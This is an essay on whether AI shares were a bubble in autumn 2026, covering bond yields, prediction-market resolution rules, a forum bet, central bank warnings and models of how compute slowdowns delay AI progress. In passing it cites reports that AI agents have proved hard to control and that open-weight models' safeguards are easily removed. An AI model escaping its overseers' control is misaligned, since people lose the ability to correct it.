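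Theory does not settle whether expecting transformative AI raises or lowers interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, used a different model and found that such expectations could raise rates well before any breakthrough. Anyone inferring investors' beliefs from yields must first choose between such models, which is Fama's joint-hypothesis problem again.

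Company spending suggests higher growth expectations than bond yields do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, argued that technology companies' capital expenditure implies expectations of high economic growth, though with great uncertainty. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. The people who order data centres and the people who buy 30-year bonds may simply disagree about future growth.

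### Do bond traders think about this at all?

Market prices reflect only the beliefs that people trade on. A commenter replied to Chow and colleagues that bond traders' heads "don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all", and that the few who did consider it controlled too little money to affect prices. If so, low interest rates in 2022 were evidence that traders weren't paying attention to transformative AI. Others answered that if traders ignored an important possibility, somebody would eventually profit by trading on it. Another commenter thought some investors had a view of the next five or ten years, but hardly anyone was trying to forecast 30 years ahead.

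Andrews and Farboodi's results count somewhat against the first commenter, because traders who never thought about AI's wider effects would not move government bonds when a model came out. But traders could produce a reaction of a tenth of a point by thinking about AI's effects on inflation or tax revenue, without considering extinction or 30% growth.

Market prices sometimes reflect information before the public has it. Chow and colleagues give the example of Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. After the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954, Alchian worked out from a 461% rise in the shares of lithium producers that the bombs contained lithium, which was secret. The question of what the bombs contained had one answer, and a few small companies stood to profit from it quickly. Neither is true of the question of what AI will be able to do in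 2050.

The commenters argued about a closer parallel, the Covid-19 pandemic. American shares began to crash on 20 February 2020, weeks after some forum members had started preparing for the virus. Defenders of the market replied that investors were waiting for evidence of spread in several countries, which appeared at about the time of the crash. The commenters also disagreed about what a reasonable investor should have believed, so the episode did not settle much.

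### Collecting on the bet

Chow and colleagues suggested that anyone who disagreed with the bond market should bet against it. Such an investor can short long-term government bonds, whose prices fall when rates rise. They estimated that a three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of a fund holding long-term inflation-protected bonds by about 60%, and that $1 trillion was at stake in American government bonds.

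An investor who makes this bet profits only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the money. If AI causes extinction without much warning, the bet pays nothing. If AI brings abundance, the bet pays when the investor needs money least. Before any payoff, the investor may wait for years while prices move the wrong way and lenders demand more collateral. An employee of a trading firm would also struggle to get permission for the bet. One commenter made this point about Jane Street, which does not make bets on interest rates that last for years.

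Chow and colleagues answered the extinction problem by pointing out that somebody who expects the world to end can borrow and spend the money now, which works even if market prices never adjust. But few households can borrow large sums for 30 years at the government's rate, and those who try must keep up the repayments in the meantime. If informed people can't bet much, their beliefs will have little effect on yields, and low rates will be weaker evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

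### What a fall in AI shares can reveal

Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields, as Chow and colleagues argued. An AI company's shares would become worthless if AI caused extinction, so a high price cannot reflect an expectation of AI that powerful and destructive. Governments might take over a company that built transformative AI, or the profits might go to others. The company that makes the breakthrough might also be private, as Anthropic was until November 2026.

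Faster growth can even lower share prices, because it raises the discount rate as well as profits. The discount rate for a share is the safe interest rate plus an extra return for risk. Take the $1,000 billion company from the finance section again, with its discount rate of 9% and growth of 4%. Suppose AI adds two points to the growth of the whole economy and of this company's profits:

| Value of a | Discount rate | Profit growth | Value of the company |
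|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 6% | $1,250 billion |
| 1 | 11% | 6% | $1,000 billion |
| 2 | 13% | 6% | $714 billion |

If a is 2, the company loses 29% of its value because AI is doing more for the economy. Finance researchers often assume that a is below 1, while macroeconomists often assume it is above 1, so they would expect the same technological news to move share prices in opposite directions.

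A fall in AI shares is therefore evidence about capabilities only in particular circumstances. What happens to other assets at the same time helps to identify the cause. Roughly, one would expect this:

| What investors learn | AI developers | Chip makers | Companies AI might replace | Long-term bond yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is less capable than they thought | fall | fall | rise | unclear |
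| Interest rates will stay higher | fall | fall | fall | rise |
| A cheap rival has caught up | fall | unclear | fall | little change |
| Cloud companies will build less | unclear | fall | little change | little change |

The falls in Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares after Kimi K3's release fit the third row. The autumn falls fit the second and fourth rows better than the first. Bond yields were rising, and chip makers' shares fell furthest among large groups of AI shares. Adobe's shares had also fallen over the year, even though a loss of faith in AI should have helped them.

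A fall in an AI developer's share price would be easiest to read as news about capabilities if its new model failed publicly at launch and, within hours, its shares dropped and Adobe's rose. But anyone could then test the model directly. The share price would add an estimate of what the failure will cost the company, which is a forecast of profit. A fall before any public news would be more informative, because insiders or early testers might know something about the model, but they might instead know about a lost customer or an accounting investigation.

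We can learn little about future AI capabilities from how markets react to ordinary model releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around the 30 dates they studied, whether forecasters thought the news was good or bad. Björkegren's results for technology shares were too noisy to support a conclusion.

A share index is an even worse guide. The S&P 500 includes the profits of banks, oil companies and supermarkets, and even its technology companies earn much of their money from phones, advertising and office software. Its level reflects investors' guesses about all these profits in every future year, discounted at a rate that changes daily. No level of the index corresponds to AI being able to run a clinical trial or manage a building site by 2030. Metaculus forecasters were badly wrong about the Riemann hypothesis, but they had named an event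 and a date, so everyone could see the mistake.

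## How have forecasters defined the bursting of an AI bubble?

Neither Krugman nor Roubini had said before the autumn of 2026 what a burst bubble would look like. Several bettors and websites have written *resolution criteria* for the AI bubble. These are the conditions that decide whether a prediction came true, and they give different answers about whether the bubble burst that autumn.

### Polymarket's contract

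Polymarket is a website where people trade shares in future events. A share in the correct outcome pays $1, so a "Yes" share that costs 12 cents implies a 12% chance. Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* opened on 19 November 2025. Its "Yes" shares pay out if at least three of these six things happen within 90 days:

- Nvidia's shares close 50% below their all-time high.
- SOXX, a fund that holds shares in about 30 chip companies, closes 40% below its all-time high.
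- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The price of renting an H100, an older Nvidia AI chip, stays at $1 or less for five days in a row, according to an index published by the company Silicon Data.
- One of five hardware suppliers (TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista Networks and Super Micro Computer) closes 50% below its all-time high.

The contract requires three of six events, so one company's bad luck is not enough to meet its terms. But three of the six are falls in chip and hardware shares, which tend to happen together. Nvidia and Broadcom made up almost 16% of the chip fund in November 2026. A slump in these shares could therefore meet the contract's terms even if AI companies' sales kept growing and nobody went bankrupt.

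The other triggers differ in what they would show. A bankruptcy would support the earnings claim, at least for one company. A very low H100 rental price could mean that companies had built too many data centres, or that newer chips had made the H100 obsolete. Someone might buy OpenAI because it was failing, or pay a very high price for it because it was doing well.

### What traders thought the chances were

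Polymarket also offered the contract with earlier deadlines, at the end of 2025 and of March 2026. Both expired without a burst. The price of the version that runs to 31 December 2026 fell through the year:

| Date | Implied chance of a burst by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early June 2026 | 22.5% |
| August 2026 | 12% |
| 10 October 2026 | 6% |

The price fell partly because less time remained. If traders had still expected the same monthly risk as in June, the price on 10 October, four days after Nvidia's shares peaked, would have been about 9%. It was 6%, so they had also come to expect less risk each month.

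24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) took the contract's price to mean a 94% chance that "the AI trade" would hold through December. The 94% was the chance that fewer than three of the contract's listed events would happen, so AI shares could fall very far without the contract paying out. Six weeks after the article, Nvidia had lost almost half its value and the contract had still not paid out.

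The price is also a rough measure, because few people trade the contract. *AI bubble burst by...?*, a page showing the same contract on another trading site, Accrue, listed $2.9 million in total trades but only $4,000 in the latest 24 hours. It listed $14,000 available to trade against, so a single determined buyer could have moved the price.

In November, The Intellectualist (2026), in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds*, reported that economists at London Business School and Cambridge had analysed 170 years of financial journalism and put the chance that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026 as high as 97%. Other methods in the same research gave different estimates. The 97% is compatible with Polymarket's 6% because AI shares could be in a bubble that doesn't burst before Polymarket's deadline. Polymarket's forecast will be settled by January, but nobody will ever be able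 to check the 97%.

### Checking the triggers

The contract came closest to paying out on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's flotation:

| Trigger | 20 November 2026 | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia down 50% | no, 47.5% down | no |
| SOXX down 40% | almost certainly, about 44% down | 37% down on 4 December |
| OpenAI or Anthropic bankrupt | no | no |
| OpenAI acquired | no | no |
| H100 rental at $1 or less | unconfirmed | unconfirmed |
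| A supplier down 50% | possibly Super Micro | possibly Super Micro |

Nvidia would have met its trigger if its shares had fallen a further 4.8%. *Nvidia Falls 32% in Nvidia Share Price Sell-off After Oct. 6 Peak* (Morgan, 2026) gives a smaller loss, which seems to fit the price after Jensen Huang's return the following Monday better than the price that Friday. By 30 November the shares were at $152.55 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). That would meet the trigger only if they had once traded at $305, about 50% above their price at the end of October.

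Stock Analysis' *iShares Semiconductor ETF (SOXX)* gives the chip fund's high as $218.65, so the fund had to close at $131.19 or less. On 20 November it traded between $122.20 and $135.41, after closing at $137.95 the day before. *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which covers similar companies, fell 10.73% that day. A fall of that size would have left the fund at about $123.

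The contract's rules call SOXX the "iShares PHLX Semiconductor ETF", but the fund now follows a different index, run by the New York Stock Exchange. The error made no difference this time. The PHLX index closed at 8,408.59, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). That was 42.5% below its June record, a larger fall than Newman's 38% and past the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues counted as a crash. If one had fallen 41% and the other 39%, traders would have had grounds for a dispute.

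Super Micro could have caused a bigger argument. Its shares peaked in March 2024 and had already lost more than half their value when the contract opened. Unless they had recovered by the autumn of 2026, the supplier trigger had been met from the first day. On that reading, two of the three necessary events had already happened by 20 November, and the outcome depended on whether Nvidia's shares fell another 4.8%.

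The 90-day rule is unclear too. The events must happen "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe", which might mean within 90 days of one another or within the 90 days before the deadline. If it means the latter, the window opened on 2 October.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains how often such rules differ from ordinary meaning. For example, a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power counted anything that prevented him from carrying out his duties, so being stuck in a lift for half an hour might qualify. At Kalshi, a staff member decides such cases, while its rival Polymarket uses a much more complicated procedure.

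### What counts as a fall

The chip fund had returned about 32%, including dividends, over the year to 20 November, when it met its condition for a burst bubble. The contract had opened almost exactly a year earlier, so someone who bought the fund then was still well ahead. The contract measures falls from the all-time high, which had kept rising until June.

The answer would have been different if the contract had measured the fall from the fund's price when the contract opened, because the fund was still far from a 40% drop by that measure. A bettor who thinks AI shares were already too expensive in November 2025 would prefer that starting point, since those prices had not collapsed, while one who thinks the bubble grew in 2026 would prefer the one Polymarket used.

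The contract also counts a fall in share prices whatever its cause. Most of Nvidia's fall came during the scandal over Huang, and all of it counted. A single low closing price is enough to meet a share trigger, but the H100's rental price has to stay low for five days.

### The Effective Altruism Forum bet

In 2025 two members of the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt and Marcus (an experienced trader, not the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus), bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash, and Marcus pays $25,000 if there is. The bet breaks even at a crash probability of 5 / (5 + 25), or 16.7%.

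Remmelt put the chance of winning at roughly a quarter, and Marcus put it at about 4%, so both expected to gain:

Remmelt: 0.25 × $25,000 − 0.75 × $5,000 = $2,500

Marcus: 0.96 × $5,000 − 0.04 × $25,000 = $3,800

Remmelt also treated the bet as a hedge, because if the market crashed, the winnings would go to somebody organising communities to resist the weakened AI companies. A person who needs money more after a crash may accept worse odds, so the 16.7% is not exactly anyone's forecast.

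A crash means that at least two of three revenue figures fall below a threshold:

| Measure | Crash if below | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 or 2026 | $1.6 billion | roughly $13 billion in 2025 |
| Anthropic's revenue in 2025 or 2026 | $400 million | about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue in any quarter up to the end of 2026 | $8.5 billion | $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 |

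Remmelt has almost certainly lost. Nvidia's data-centre sales would have to fall by 92% to reach the threshold. By late November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Ehsan relays, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, or $1.6 billion every 12 days.

The same report said that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months and was almost 20% below the company's own target. The PHLX index fell 6.4% on 4 December, the day of that news. Investors treat a 20% shortfall as a serious disappointment, but the bet required a fall of about 97%.

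The bettors wanted companies with public and verifiable revenue figures. Nvidia, which had looked safest because it publishes accounts every quarter, said it would miss the 4 December deadline for filing its latest ones, and regulators are investigating its accounting. The bet has no rule for revenue that a company later corrects, but this hardly matters here, because a correction would have to remove more than nine-tenths of Nvidia's sales to change the outcome.

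### Why the criteria were a compromise

Remmelt expected a crash by 2029 because AI companies were spending too much on data centres to run products that rivals could copy. But Remmelt thought investment would most plausibly crash while subscription income held up. If that had happened in 2026, Remmelt could have lost the bet even though the forecast was right. Another forum member pointed out this mismatch between the forecast and the bet in the comments.

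Remmelt first suggested measures of investment, such as AI's share of venture capital deals falling below 30% or Anthropic's valuation falling below $30 billion. Marcus wanted to avoid measures that interest rates, tariffs or the wider stock market could affect. In the autumn of 2026, for example, rising interest rates pushed down many share prices at once.

The investment measures had other weaknesses. A single large funding round for SpaceX or the payments company Stripe could have distorted the venture capital figures. Remmelt worried that Anthropic's managers would refuse to sell shares at a lower price unless they had to, like homeowners who will not sell in a downturn. A measure based on the size of the next funding round had the opposite fault of triggering too easily, because a company might raise a small extra sum for ordinary reasons.

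Marcus suggested counting how many of the start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley investor, worked on AI, and thought Y Combinator's staff would notice a change early. But Remmelt thought the staff were so close to the excitement that they would be the last to give up on it.

So the bettors settled on revenue, which tests an extreme form of the earnings claim. Remmelt admitted that this captured the original view only indirectly, and that asking for high odds had meant giving something up.

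### Four verdicts on one autumn

A question on a play-money forecasting site, *AI bubble pops in 2026?*, used a looser definition. It resolves to "Yes" after a sustained fall of 20% in seven large technology companies. It also resolves to "Yes" if the Nasdaq 100 falls 15% within three months and major financial media blame the fall on an AI bubble bursting. Forecasters gave "Yes" a 45% chance in December 2025.

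By 20 November the broader Nasdaq index had lost 17.9%, and the Nasdaq 100, which contains its largest companies, had probably fallen about as much. Two days later the *Wall Street Journal* asked in a headline whether the AI bubble had already burst. Whoever resolves the forecasting question must decide whether a headline phrased as a question counts as blaming the fall on a bubble.

None of these definitions measures what AI can do. A bet on the capability claim might count the bubble as burst if no model beats the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index for a year. The latest record dates from November 2026, so this could not happen before November 2027.

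| Definition | What it mainly tests | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket's three events out of six | falls in share prices | not yet, with one event almost certain and perhaps two |
| The forum bet's two revenue figures out of three | earnings claim | no, and none is close |
| The play-money question | falls in share prices and how the press explains them | probably yes |
| No new capability record for a year | capability claim | no |

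Someone who said in 2025 that the AI bubble would burst in 2026 was therefore probably right by one definition, very nearly right by another and clearly wrong by two. Conversely, if AI stopped improving while investors stayed enthusiastic, the capability bet would succeed even if share prices doubled.

### A claim nobody can score

In April 2017, Furman mistakenly called Tesla a bubble, without giving a date or threshold for its bursting. The shares have soared since. He told Krugman that they may collapse one day, but that "there's no collapse that's going to make me correct".

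That is an unusually honest way to judge one's own forecast. Nothing in the original claim would have stopped a forecaster from insisting that the crash was still coming, or from claiming success early. By June 2019 Tesla's shares were about 40% below their level of April 2017. A bet on a fall of a third within three years would have won, but the same bet with a 2026 deadline, judged by the price on the last day, would have lost badly.

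Furman suggests judging people by where they put their money. His own savings are in a global stock fund, which implies that AI is not a bubble in his view. Bernstein, who thinks it probably is one, has only partly sold out of the sector, and his only example was that he owns no SpaceX shares. Their portfolios show some commitment, but they don't include a deadline for a bubble to burst either. Furman could also hold the same fund because he doubts that he can time the market.

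A forecast with a date and a threshold can be scored. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the forum bet ends without a crash, Marcus's 4% would score 0.04² = 0.0016 and Remmelt's 25% would score 0.25² = 0.0625. Marcus would have the better score, but one result is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster, since events with a 25% chance fail to happen three times out of four. Furman's call has no probability to put into the formula and no result to compare it with.

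### How to write a question that can be scored

Remmelt's reasons concerned investment, but the bet concerned revenue, so its result will be weak evidence for or against those reasons. A bet on share prices would suit someone who expects AI shares to fall, while a bet on a test of AI ability would suit someone who expects AI to stop improving.

A definition also needs to name the exact asset or ability. "Seven large technology companies" could mean their average or each one separately, and in autumn 2026 those would have given very different figures. The threshold needs a starting point, a size, and a rule for how long the change must last. If SOXX had needed to stay 40% below its high for a month, its fall in November would not have counted.

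A deadline stops a forecaster from predicting a crash indefinitely, but it should match the forecast. Remmelt thought a crash was likely by 2029 but accepted a 2026 deadline for a bet, so losing the bet gives Remmelt little reason to abandon the 2029 forecast.

The hardest part of defining a burst is listing the events that do not count. Marcus expected that if Remmelt won, it would probably be because fraud or internal turmoil had brought down one of the companies, which is roughly what investors feared at Nvidia in November. But if a rule excludes scandals, somebody has to decide how much of a fall the scandal caused. A mechanical rule avoids some of these judgments. For example, a bet could require the chip fund to fall 30 percentage points more than the S&P 500, which removes most of the effect of a general market slump.

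Here is one possible question for each claim:

| Claim | Question | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | At the end of 2027, will the best result on the Remote Labor Index be less than five percentage points above the best result a year earlier? | Changes to the projects or the way people grade them |
| Earnings | Will Anthropic report an operating loss for 2028? | One-off costs, such as a legal settlement |
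| Overbuilding | Will Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together write off more than $50 billion of data-centre equipment by the end of 2028? | Damage from fire, storms or war |
| Price | From the end of 2026 to the end of 2031, will SOXX return less than ten-year US government bonds, including dividends? | Share splits and changes to the fund's name |

The question about prices is the weakest of the four because it has to use later returns as a stand-in for fundamental value. A five-year period at least prevents a brief event, such as a bad week or a chief executive's resignation and return, from deciding the answer.

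## What goes wrong when the claims are confused?

Most people who buy shares, choose a degree or vote on a law based on talk of an AI bubble never write down what would prove them wrong. They often confuse claims about prices with claims about capabilities. Two common mistakes are to conclude from the fact that AI works that shares are not overpriced, and to conclude from a fall in share prices that AI was hype.

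### "AI works, so the shares are not overpriced"

In an April 2026 essay, Norman rejected the word "bubble" because AI is useful. Norman also concluded that even a large fall in valuations would mostly hurt venture capital funds and would not spread through the stock market as the dot-com crash had. Seven months later, by Croucher's figure, companies listed on the Nasdaq lost over $4 trillion of market value in a week. Norman had been thinking of start-ups, but much of the money invested in AI was in listed chip makers and cloud companies.

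Norman also argues that casual users badly underestimate AI, and calls this a "capability gap" instead of a bubble. Norman may be right about the users, but they do not set share prices. Norman describes the investors who do set the prices of software companies as "essentially betting on what other investors think the future will be". That is close to Stiglitz's definition of a bubble, in which a price is high because people expect others to pay more later.

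Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a broader version of the inference at a conference in October 2025. Thornhill (2025), in *AI's double bubble trouble*, reports that Schmidt called AI "underhyped, not overhyped" and said that a company that built an AI exceeding the sum of human knowledge would be worth "a very, very large number". But the buyer of a share has to know which company will build it, whether rivals will copy it, and how much of that value today's price already includes. When Thornhill raised the risk of overbuilding, Schmidt replied that the investors "are not stupid", but many people who bought internet shares in 1999 were not stupid either.

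Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, did not confuse the two claims. By Thornhill's account, he expected AI to transform the economy but also thought there was a bubble in which many people would lose a lot of money.

### "The shares fell, so AI was hype"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus came close to this inference on 16 November 2026, as technology shares fell for a second week. In *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026), he declared the current AI bubble finished. Most of his reasons were about earnings and did not depend on AI being weak. He argued that Nvidia was unlikely to keep financing its customers, and that developers of large language models struggled to make a profit because rivals could copy their technology. But he also described people leaping "from one fad to another", from crypto to NFTs to generative AI. Four days later an AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Marcus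 himself found amazing and which shows a kind of capability that NFTs lack.

Three days earlier, he made a related inference in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), writing that studies showing poor returns on AI spending seemed to confirm his warnings that the models were unreliable. Unreliable models would produce poor returns, but so would reliable models in companies that had not reorganised their work, which is how the MIT researchers explained the disappointing results they found in 2025. He made a stronger point next, that even if the models improve, they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. That is a claim about overbuilding, and it could be true even while AI keeps setting new records.

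Readers can also confuse the two claims when nobody has said that AI is weak. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund, the Bank of England and several large banks were warning that valuations had reached levels last seen in the dot-com boom. Thornhill wrote that their implicit message was "that AI is overhyped". The Bank of England's governor said something quite different three weeks later.

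### What the confusion costs

An investor who bought Nvidia shares at their peak on 6 October 2026 because AI was plainly getting better was right about AI. But by 20 November the shares had lost 47.5% and needed to rise about 90% to return to the purchase price. An investor who sold Anthropic shares at their lowest price the following week because the fall seemed to expose AI as hype missed a rise of two-thirds by 3 December. Neither could have known what the price would do next, but both relied on evidence that was a poor guide to what the shares were worth.

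Companies that buy AI tools can make the same mistake with their budgets. In *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (2026), Stringham, who helps mid-sized companies adopt AI, describes budgets based on press releases and the fear of falling behind. Executives handed out chatbot licences as if access alone would change how people worked. A company that buys licences because AI shares are rising will probably cancel them when the shares fall, without checking at either point whether the tool does the job. Stringham also warns against treating AI as a single technology at one stage of development. Software that drafts text and agents that carry out long tasks are useful to different degrees, and a share index doesn't measure how useful each one is.

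The stakes are higher for workers and students because retraining takes years. Someone deciding whether to become a 3D animator needs to know how well AI animates and how quickly it is improving. The best result on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI directly on freelance work, rose from 15.8% in July 2026 to 41.3% in November. Chip makers' shares fell by about 40% between June and 20 November. A student who judged AI's progress by share prices would have concluded that the threat to freelance work was receding, when the index showed it was growing.

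Share prices do matter for some career decisions. Companies hire when investors give them money, so a crash would eliminate jobs at start-ups and on data centre building sites. After the dot-com crash, the American economy took four years to regain the jobs it lost, according to Baker's *Why the Bursting of the AI Bubble Would Be Good*. A web designer who graduated in 2001 had learned a useful skill but still faced a bad job market. It may therefore make sense to watch the boom when choosing an employer and tests of AI's abilities when choosing what to learn.

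In a speech in May 2026, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called AI the likely next "general-purpose technology", meaning one that changes most kinds of work, as electricity did. Bailey (2026) said past experience suggested that the gains might be slow, might need further inventions, and would affect jobs in ways that are hard to foresee, so investment in skills was essential. His case for this does not depend on the price of AI shares.

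### How central banks word their warnings

Central banks have distinguished the two claims more carefully than most commentators. On 6 November 2025, Bailey said AI was more likely than not to be the next big source of productivity growth. He added that "we could have a bubble" because markets were pricing an uncertain stream of future returns, and that the two things were "not inconsistent" (Holton 2025, *BoE's Bailey*). A month later, the Bank of England warned of a "sharp correction" in prices and called the valuations of AI companies "particularly stretched", according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*.

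In a speech published on 9 November 2026, Bailey listed several ways the boom could go wrong, which EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* summarises:

- Markets could overestimate the returns even if AI delivers useful results.
- The returns could be as large as investors expect but arrive later.
- Investors could price competing companies as though all of them will win.
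- The public could lose trust in AI, which would lower the value of AI companies until somebody dealt with the cause.

The first three can happen even if AI works perfectly. The third happens when investors apply Furman's "small probabilities of infinity" to too many rivals at once. Bailey did not say that a bubble existed, and called bubble spotting "an imprecise science".

The same institutions do warn about what AI can do, but as a separate danger. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial rules for the G20 countries. His August 2026 letter to their finance ministers warned of both, according to the FSB (2026). The Bank's own *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 and the ECB's review of the same month did likewise:

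| Warning | On prices and debt | On what AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| FSB letter, August 2026 | Borrowing by investors, high valuations and optimism about AI could amplify a market correction | Frontier models could sharply increase cyber risk |
| ECB, November 2026 | Valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" | AI may raise productivity greatly, but it amplifies cyber threats |
| Bank of England, 26 November 2026 | Investors keep changing their minds about AI companies' future earnings, and the financing is complex, circular and opaque | AI agents and open-weight models have become more sophisticated, and incidents have shown how hard agents are to control |

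The Bank of England published its report six days after Nvidia's shares fell 14%, and still judged that AI's capabilities had grown since July and that cyber risk had risen.

The two kinds of warning call for different action. A regulator can guard against falling prices and bad debts by making banks hold more capital or finding out who has lent to whom. To guard against dangerous capabilities, Bailey wants more testing of models before and after release, better reporting of incidents, and possibly more ways for people to intervene. A regulator who took the autumn's price falls as proof that AI was hype might relax these latter precautions at a bad time; Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank fears cheap open-weight models, whose safeguards are easier to remove, will make advanced AI more useful to criminals.

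The opposite confusion is also dangerous. A regulator convinced that AI will transform the economy might stop worrying about the debt, even though companies can go bankrupt when their technology succeeds. Press coverage makes both mistakes easier. The Week's *The AI bubble and warnings of doom* put Bailey's remarks about increasingly autonomous AI under the same headline as an explanation of stock market bubbles, so a hurried reader could mistake them for a single prediction.

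### Is AI less dangerous if it is a bubble?

Apparently no central bank or prominent lawmaker has publicly cited a bubble as a reason to take AI's risks less seriously. In the autumn of 2026, while AI shares were falling, US voters elected a Congress that promised tougher AI regulation. Marcus counted the end of the companies' "free pass" in Washington among the causes of the crash.

The argument could still tempt a lawmaker who wants to put off a difficult bill, and it would need two steps:

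1. AI shares fell because investors learned that AI was less capable than they had thought.
2. Less capable AI is less dangerous.

The autumn evidence is against the first step, because the falls fit higher interest rates, a scandal at Nvidia and doubts about spending better than they fit any technical disappointment.

The second step is true of some dangers and false of others. A model that cannot find security flaws in software is no use to a hacker, and an AI that cannot improve itself will not get out of control that way. But an unreliable system that banks, airlines or hospitals depend on is dangerous because of its weaknesses. Marcus, who doubts AI's abilities more than most, suspected that AI-written code had caused a large Microsoft outage that November, though he had not shown it. His worry is consistent with his low opinion of the technology.

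A crash would also leave existing models in place. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, and if companies have built too many data centres, the price of running such a model will probably fall. So a lawmaker who wants to know how dangerous AI is should look at tests of the models and records of what has gone wrong.

### How falling prices could slow AI down

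The claims are logically separate, but a fall in prices can change what AI will be able to do a few years later. Developers improve AI largely by using more computing power, and investors pay for much of it. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on investors to fund their growth, and the hyperscalers now rely on lenders too. If share prices fall, companies can raise less by selling shares, and if lenders become more cautious, borrowing costs more.

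The cost estimates in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, show why the growth of compute depends so much on investors. The post estimates that a five-gigawatt data centre campus would cost $200 billion, with $140 billion for computing equipment and $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power. At the same prices, a campus ten times as large would cost $2,000 billion, almost three times the combined planned spending of the four largest hyperscalers in 2026. According to the post, cost would probably slow the growth of compute even without a crash.

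#### An estimate tied to compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would affect AI progress. It measures progress by *time horizon*, a metric from METR, where Becker works. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

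Their model has two parts. A longer time horizon comes from more training compute, better algorithms or both. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute, and good ideas may become harder to find. Since compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies a simple rule:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the constant c from OpenAI's record, using its tax filings and data from Epoch AI. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

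Whitfill and colleagues checked the rule on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms but differ in how much compute was used to train them, so differences in ability should come mainly from compute. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope for both families. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after adjusting for the amount of training data. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

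They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own forecast of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028:

- AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.
- AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend suggested.

The second delay is longer because AI reaches the harder milestone later, so more of the progress toward it happens in the slow period. Both estimates assume that investors fund everything OpenAI planned. A crash that cut those plans would make both delays longer.

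The dates are already old because progress has sped up. Another LessWrong post, *METR Time Horizons*, used METR's updated tests to calculate that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. At tenfold a year, the time horizon would grow from a working day to a working month, about 21 times as long, in 1.3 years. If compute grew half as fast, under the rule this would take 2.6 years.

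#### If AI helps to improve AI

The rule assumes that compute, rather than the number or skill of researchers, limits progress. It therefore excludes a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve their own software so quickly that progress keeps accelerating without more chips. In November 2026, METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, which makes the assumption less safe than it was a year earlier. If AI researchers can get more out of the same chips, a shortage of money will delay progress less.

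*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how countries could verify limits on AI, uses a model that includes this effect:

pace of progress = research productivity × √(research compute)

The pace of research grows with the square root of the compute used for it, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. Research productivity also grows as AI becomes more capable, rising tenfold between an AI that can automate coding and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The paper assumes that compute doubles every six months. Under that assumption, AI in the paper's model progresses from the first level to the second in about 18 months, with the first half of the progress taking 15 months and the second half taking three.

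The same settings also show what a slump in investment would do. The first row below is the paper's result, and the others follow from its formula if research keeps the same share of compute:

| What happens to compute | Months from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists |
|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 18 |
| Doubles every year | 22 |
| Stops growing | 32 |
| Halves at once, then stops growing | 45 |

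In this model, even a severe slump delays such AI by a little over two years. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, progress would eventually slow to a crawl if compute stopped growing. The difference comes almost entirely from whether better AI speeds up research, and nobody has measured that effect well enough to choose between the models. The tenfold rise in research productivity and the square root are both assumptions.

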